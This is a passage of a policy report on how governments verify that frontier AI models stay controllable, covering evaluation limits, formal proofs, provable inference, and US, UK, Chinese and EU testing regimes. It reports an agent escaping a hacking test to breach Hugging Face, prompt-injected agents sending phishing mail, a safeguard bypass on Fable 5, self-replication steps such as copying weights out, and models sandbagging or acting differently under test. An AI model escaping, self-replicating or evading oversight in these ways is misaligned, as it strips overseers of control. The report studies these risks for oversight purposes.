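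They propose that developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them. Development of high-risk systems should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that, with current methods, tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their best example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. They also doubt that anyone can verify a model's propensities by watching its behaviour. A "honeypot", a staged chance to misbehave unobserved, can expose a bad model but can't show that a model is good.

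The claim about upper bounds is right about proof, but a failed test can still be meaningful evidence that a model lacks a capability. Clymer and colleagues had already argued that if a model fails a task after training on demonstrations, this is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the demonstrated methods. Combined with a wide safety margin, such evidence can justify confidence about a weak model. The margin may need to be very wide, since a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about fourteenfold even on a single attempt.

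The proposal to halt is more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of their assumptions can't currently be justified, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly to high-risk systems would have to stop much frontier development immediately. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* offers a more flexible standard, in which the required evidence depends on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. That seems workable for most uses of AI. For an irreversible loss of control, it may have much the same effect as Barnett and Thiergart's rule, because the severity and irreversibility would call for very strong evidence.

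### What mathematics can prove

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those no tester would think of, but some computer scientists have argued that a proof of control is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this argument on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

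They prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program, Harm, could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

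Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but many particular programs are easy to prove harmless, such as one that prints a single word and stops. A language model with fixed weights and a cap on the length of its input and output does a finite amount of arithmetic, so in principle one could try every input. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The obstacles for a particular model are therefore the size of the search and the lack of a precise definition of harm, rather than undecidability.

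An agent that can write and run its own programs, with storage that keeps expanding, comes closer to the machine in the theorem. Its operator can still impose time limits and block any action that a checker fails to prove safe. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, which would sometimes block harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the control strategy to stop harmful actions and allow all others. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works for restricted classes of software such as train scheduling. But they argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

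Proofs about ordinary code have meanwhile become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. One of the bugs it found, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary testing could easily miss it for years.

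A separate program, Rocq, checked these proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude to accept them. This is about as close as AI work currently gets to verification without trust. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense when writing proofs, because a small checker, itself verified, will reject anything invalid.

The guarantee covers only what the specification covers. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a modelled version of the Linux operating system. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of another program, which had a machine-checked proof. The proved code produced no memory errors, but the tester found two bugs in parts that the proof did not cover.

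Someone also has to know what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it is meant to follow. When the model tried to prove informally that the programs were correct, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers told it the rule, but only 8 if it had to infer the rule from the code.

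Nobody has written down the rule that a proof about a model's behaviour would need to establish. "Stay within the task that the operator intended" depends on context and on what people want, so it lacks the exact meaning of a rule like "never write outside this block of memory". A proof would also have to cover billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote with a purpose in mind, and an outside world that nobody can model completely. Proofs are more promising for the software around the model. An engineer might prove that the program handling an agent's file requests never grants access to a file outside an approved list. That would be strong evidence about restriction, but not about whether the model accepts correction or would misuse the files it is allowed to open.

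### Records that an outsider can check

A more basic problem is that an evaluator may not know whether the model it tested is the one customers get. Cryptography can help with this. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that the provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if another model wrote the reply.

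Checking a proof costs less than producing one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a checker needs about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens, while the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip. At that speed, a service with 10 million such requests a day would need more than 1,000 chips to produce the proofs. Spot checks would cost much less. If a provider secretly substituted another model in 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, as long as the provider could not predict which requests an inspector would pick.

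FlashProve is not ready for this. It works only with one model design, mixture of experts, and at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than an agent uses. It also requires a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and commercial services usually run models differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position, even though no one had swapped the model.

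Even a perfect check of which model produced a reply would not show what an agent did with its tools. For that, an inspector needs a log that nobody can alter without detection. A common method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. If an outside party holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the operator cannot rewrite the history unnoticed. But this method does not show that the log was complete. The log could still omit actions that the software never recorded, or the activity of a copy of the model running on a machine that the inspectors don't know about.

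*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) proposes international verification built on tools like these. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's CISS, wrote it shortly after UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents. Dong objects that American institutions largely set the standards by which American firms' models count as safe, and that access to the models follows geopolitical camps. Washington, meanwhile, gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong therefore proposes verifying safety without waiting for trust, as Cold War rivals did when they relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections because they did not trust each other.

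Under the proposal, evaluators would test a model's most troubling capabilities before release, including deception and manipulation, and third parties could replicate the tests. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. Cryptographic proofs would let outsiders check these facts without seeing the weights or data. Dong argues that verification has to be continuous rather than a one-off certification, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

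The case for continuous checking is strong, and it fits the statistics, because records of real use are the best way to find out whether real use differs from the test. But these records may reveal a failure only after it has done harm, so they are most useful where failures start small and someone can still intervene. Dong is too optimistic in suggesting that mathematical proof can settle outright whether AI-written code behaves as claimed. A proof can settle whether the code meets its specification, but the two sides would still have to agree on the specification.

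Dong acknowledges that governments will keep disputing where to draw red lines and where the test data should come from. If rival states design a test jointly and can both inspect it in full, developers in both countries may be able to train their models to pass it. Inspectors could keep some test cases secret and let the other side examine them only under supervision, but each side would then have to trust the other's inspectors not to leak them.

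## State testing by agreement: the United States and the United Kingdom

All of these methods require a government to have access to the model. In the United States and the United Kingdom, official testers generally see an unreleased model only because its developer has agreed to share it. Developers have signed agreements with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now called CAISSI. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a second US arrangement, a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. UK AISI does the testing in Britain.

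| | US testing centre | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer shares a model, or the centre picks a public one | A developer asks whether its model is over a threshold | A developer shares a model, or the institute picks a public one |
| Access | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Voluntary agreement |
| Test areas | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, safeguards, abilities relevant to loss of control |
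| Threshold | None published | Classified; the National Security Agency (NSA) decides | No pass mark |
| After a bad result | Feedback to the developer and other agencies | No penalty in the order itself | Feedback to the developer |
| Publication | Some reports, then a halt in 2026 | Nothing so far | Selected results and trends |

### The American testing centre

The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier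 AI National Security Testing*. The centre also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testing these versions is the right way to measure capability, because it shows what a user could do if the safeguards failed, but it provides little evidence of how well the safeguards work. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified facilities.

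Under its mandate, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST. The list does not include loss of control, although "such as" leaves room for it. The mandate mentions backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. Detecting an American model that hides its behaviour from its own developer is therefore not among the centre's stated priorities.

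The centre needs no agreement for a model with open weights. It could download and assess GLM-5.2 like anyone else, but only after Z.ai released it.

In September 2025 the centre published an earlier, similar evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a job. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The test measured how easily an outsider can take over an agent, which matters to anyone who has to keep one within its task, but it did not address what the agent would do without interference.

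No one is required to act on a bad test result. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the centre has no authority to restrict a model. It can only warn the developer and the rest of the government.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic had revealed the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Much of the text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, is about defence. It tells agencies to harden government networks and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

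1. Several agencies, among them the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that description.
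4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners rather than to the public, which could give the government more time before the public release if only the partners have the model for a while.

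Only hacking ability determines whether a model is "covered", so a model that ignored every order to stop would stay below the threshold if it were poor at hacking. The benchmark is relevant to control only to the extent that hacking skill would help a model escape, and section 3 does not call for a test of whether a model would try to escape.

Three days later, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which addresses controllability more directly. The Congressional Research Service reports that it requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The requirement applies only to what the government buys or uses, not to models that companies sell to everyone else.

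Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under section 3, but not their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### The unpublished framework

An official said the government had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that it was still secret, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The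 Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the unknowns. The White House appears not to have released it by early December.

A few details have come out through the companies. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, describes a meeting where White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The framework reportedly leaves out open-source models and encourages companies to share their covered models as close to public release as possible.

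The advantage of late access is that the government tests something very like the version customers will get. But the developer has less time to fix any problems the test finds, and has probably been using the model internally for weeks. Internal use can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A government review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

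The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. While the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell how far any of these has happened.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the bar also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. According to the Atlantic Council, it included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that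 evening.

According to press reports, the government issued the order because Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what Amazon had demonstrated, and that cyber defenders routinely did such things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed senior White House official defended the order to Politico as "a last resort", used only after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate.

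The government made almost no evidence public. It did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), although an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Officials also did not publicly identify a specific threat. Anthropic says it received no details of the security concern either (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

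The dispute depends on whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other available models did not, a factual question that a published test could have largely answered. If Anthropic was right that it did not, shutting off Fable 5 alone achieved little. If the bypass exposed much of the ability of Mythos 5, which has the same kind of underlying model, the government had good reason to worry. Answering the question would require the bypass method, the tasks, and a comparison with rival models on the same tasks. Some of that would be dangerous to publish, but the result of the comparison probably would not be.

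The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the letter lifting them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 could go only to approved American organisations. Coleman adds that Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's filters against dangerous cyber uses.

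The episode is good evidence that the American government can act on a bad assessment result. It had two of the world's most capable models withdrawn worldwide within hours, despite having no licensing law. This was possible because Anthropic ran the models as a service and could still switch them off.

The episode is much weaker evidence for government testing. Amazon reportedly found the bypass three days after the release, even though the Commerce Department had a pre-deployment testing agreement with Anthropic. Official testers may have missed the bypass, seen it and thought it tolerable, or tested a version without the safeguards that Amazon later defeated. The public record does not settle which.

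### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch but instead gave access to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the models became public the next day. The government does not appear to have published any finding about GPT-5.6, before or after the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two weeks between preview and release were used to test the models, to let defenders repair their software, or to negotiate.

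The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to a licensing regime, in which the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No statute requires a developer to ask permission, but after what happened to Anthropic, a developer that refuses a request has reason to expect punishment. On this view, OpenAI's agreement was only nominally voluntary.

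The think tank making the charge opposes the administration, though it concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same to Mythos. Its main worry is that officials could abuse the process by favouring one company over another, or one political party's organisation as a "trusted partner", without anyone finding out. The government had already been in conflict with Anthropic for months over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August a federal judge permanently blocked one of the designations, partly because it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and in September an appeals court upheld the other. Given that history, an unexplained order against Anthropic was bound to look like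 retaliation, whether or not it was.

The administration's defence is that the order explicitly disclaims licensing and that the export controls, in the account given to Politico, were an emergency measure after talks had failed. The defence is formally correct. Developers can still release a model without asking anyone, and open-source models are reportedly outside the framework. Yet in both known cases, a leading developer ended up releasing its model on the government's terms and at a time the government chose. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of those two releases, but it is harder to say from two cases in one summer whether it describes a lasting system.

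Under a formal licensing system, unlike this one, an applicant would also know the criteria, receive reasons and be able to appeal. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to provide these protections. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Council also warns that, under any scheme of this kind, companies may withhold information from testers if disclosing it could lead to a shutdown. It therefore suggests that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

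### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Experts outside the government cannot then catch a mistake, such as a benchmark that overlooks a new method of attack. The order is slightly ambiguous on this point. It clearly has the NSA's director determine the threshold, while other agencies help to develop the benchmark, and the Federation reads it as also having the director decide which models meet the threshold. That reading is plausible, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

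There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on published questions and some might teach attackers something. These reasons apply less to the criteria, such as the minimum size of network a model must be able to break into, and hardly at all to review by outsiders with security clearances. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE's national security centre, review the evaluation standards, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

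The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, a hospital or power company cannot tell how to qualify for early access.

The Atlantic Council proposes moving the lead role in evaluation from the intelligence and cyber agencies to the Commerce Department's centre, which works under publicly announced agreements. The Commerce Department could then restrict a model only after a written finding by the centre. This would separate the testers from the enforcers and leave a record that a court could examine. The centre would need to be much stronger than it is now.

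### The centre's money, silence and reporting line

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A bill now before Congress would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, a threshold ten times the centre's annual budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

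The centre has also suddenly stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. This hinders verification more than testing, because the centre can presumably still test models and brief officials, but nobody else can check its methods or learn what it found. When a developer says its model passed government testing, the public has to trust both the developer and the centre.

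Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could be right, in which case the centre would have more power to act on its findings but less credibility when reporting them.

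It is unclear what the administration wants the centre for. Trump has asked the industry for "self-policing", and the White House Accord of September 2026 relies on auditors hired by the companies. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies choose their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit a private evaluator's access or drop it, but after June 2026 would probably hesitate to do the same to the centre, even though the centre's agreements are voluntary.

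### Two bills in Congress

Two House bills would replace some of these improvised arrangements with law. Both were introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A developer therefore could not stay under the limit by splitting a model's training into an original and a series of updates. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on capabilities and risks for each new or substantially modified model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and a model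 deceiving its developer to get around controls.

The bill would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an "independent verification organisation". The government would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard does not require proof that a model is controllable, so a very useful model could pass despite serious doubts about whether its developer could shut it down.

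If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It is doubtful that this limit would have prevented the June order against Anthropic, because the government cited national security, which it could argue is a different ground.

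The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals with controllability more directly. The bill, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring a way to return to an earlier version. Companies would report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure, and it would then have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

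The bill would make stopping and withdrawal, two of the five parts of controllability, legal duties that an inspector can check. But it requires no regular drills, only verification after an emergency order, so a company might discover during the emergency that its switch did not work. The department could also act only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on an impending danger.

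The definitions leave two more gaps. An incident counts only if it occurs outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would have covered it. The bill as it stands also does not cover open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, as any case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could include an agent that misunderstood a request. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that an order be proportionate.

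Neither bill has become law. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead Trahan has been rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

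The Senate's own shutdown bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the company decide whether to use the switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected, warning that an open-ended mandate could extend to search engines and medical software.

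Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The Associated Press expects new rules to be hard to pass (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Its founding document said that it was not a regulator and would not certify any system as "safe", partly because it was unclear whether the available evaluation methods could justify doing so. From the start, therefore, the institute did not claim that a model it had tested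 must be controllable.

The Associated Press comparison puts the institute's budget at roughly $80 million a year, in a country with far fewer leading AI developers than the United States. That funding has made the institute attractive to developers, who get skilled testing for free. They give it access to some models before release, and it reports problems to them, but they decide how to respond. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, the institute had no legal means to object.

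The institute tests more areas than the American centre does. Besides hacking and help with biological and chemical weapons, it examines how well safeguards resist attack, how AI affects users and society, and which abilities a model would need to escape human control. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. It covers these parts with 20 families of tasks. On 15 of the 20, the best model of the time had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The model could rent a server and copy weights past simple defences, but it had trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

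The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 showed that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute still thought that models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions, since the tests cover simplified parts of it. It also found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but saw no sign of them doing so unprompted.

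For the question of control, the rise from 5% to 60% is more useful than any single score, because a government can use it to estimate when developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to copy themselves. The rise does not show that any model would try to do so.

The report found that models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The Mythos models have since surpassed these results. Safeguards had also improved. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. That much work would seriously hinder a casual user but only slightly slow a determined group. Harris and Cho note that the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

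British access also depends on decisions in Washington, because most of the models the institute most needs to test are American. Taken literally, the June order against Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, including the institute's British staff. Conner says one open question about the secret American framework is whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the institute could lose its pre-release access to those models even if no British official or American developer wanted that.

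## State testing by legal duty: China, the European Union and others

China, the European Union and South Korea rely less on developers' consent than Britain and the United States do, because their laws oblige developers to assess certain models and give officials the results. How much this helps keep models controllable depends on what developers must test and whether officials can intervene before a release.

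| | China: public AI services | EU: models with systemic risk | South Korea: very large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering generative AI to the public | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | At least 10^26 training operations |
| Access | Provider tests and files the results; officials can test the service | Developer tests and reports; the Commission can demand access | Developer reports to the science ministry |
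| Test content | Mainly what the model says | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Risks across the system's life, with no fixed list |
| Threshold | Fixed pass marks | Each developer sets its own | None |
| After a bad result | No launch, or an order to correct or suspend the service | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | Corrective order; small fines |
| Publication | List of approved services, without scores | Mostly confidential reports | No duty to publish test results |

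### Filing an AI service in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. If a public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The procedure has four steps:

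1. The provider assesses its training data, its model and its safeguards, or pays a specialist firm to do so.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Officials review the documents and put questions of their own to the service.
4. The national office makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list.

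Filing works more like a licence than a notification, because a provider cannot lawfully launch without completing it. The regulator can also order a provider to correct or suspend a running service.

According to China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira, providers had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, and 48 more services followed in March 2026. Specialist firms reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing. At that volume and price, the assessment is probably fairly standard and can hardly include weeks of expert work on each model.

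China does well on the first two premises of the argument, because officials see a service before the public does and can refuse it. But the duty applies only to public services, so a developer can run a much stronger model internally without filing anything. It is also doubtful whether uploading a model's weights for others to download counts as providing a service.

### What the Chinese pass marks measure

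The test methods come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard better known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but according to China Briefing, regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies have complied with binding law. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud were among the many organisations that helped draft it.

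| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data of each type | – | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable for people, 98% for software |

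An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to subvert the state, promoting violence and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical advice.

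The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A provider therefore cannot pass by training its model to refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter, so it measures a propensity, but only to say certain things. It is not very demanding, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. In the refusal test, a model that answers 4% of the questions it should refuse has about an 85% chance of passing. Someone who then made 75 different forbidden requests would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the outcomes were independent. Providers are supposed to catch some of these exchanges with keyword lists and classifiers.

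A few of the standard's requirements relate more closely to control. Providers must inspect their models for backdoors, monitor user input for injection attacks, and prepare emergency measures. They must also keep backups of their models. The stated purpose is business continuity, but backups would also make it easier to return to an earlier version. Assessors check most of the monitoring and emergency arrangements by reading documents and logs.

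None of the model tests involves ordering an agent to stop, checking whether a correction holds in new situations, or giving the model a chance to escape, so a model could get full marks and still ignore its operator.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, also considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete intensely and update their models rapidly.

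### Chinese capability tests and risk grades

The Standardization Administration of China's capability standard, GB/T 45288.2-2025, has no pass mark. For each ability, such as classifying text or writing code, the tester runs at least 200 items three times and averages the results. Software, people or another language model can mark the answers. Human markers give one to five points for each of eight qualities, including following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

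An average shows customers how a model usually performs, but it can hide a rare and dangerous ability. Solving one exceptionally hard item in one of the three runs would raise a model's average by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a security agency might care more about that success than about the rest of the score.

In May 2026, China's market regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, issued guidelines on AI measurement that are meant to make such scores more trustworthy. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that they call for reference datasets, national measurement centres and work in 14 sectors, including manufacturing, medicine and transport. They also call for research on monitoring the internal states of AI systems. That research could eventually help with control, because a tester who can see what happens inside a model depends less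 on its outward behaviour. The guidelines set out a plan for building measurement capacity, but they do not add a test that a developer must pass.
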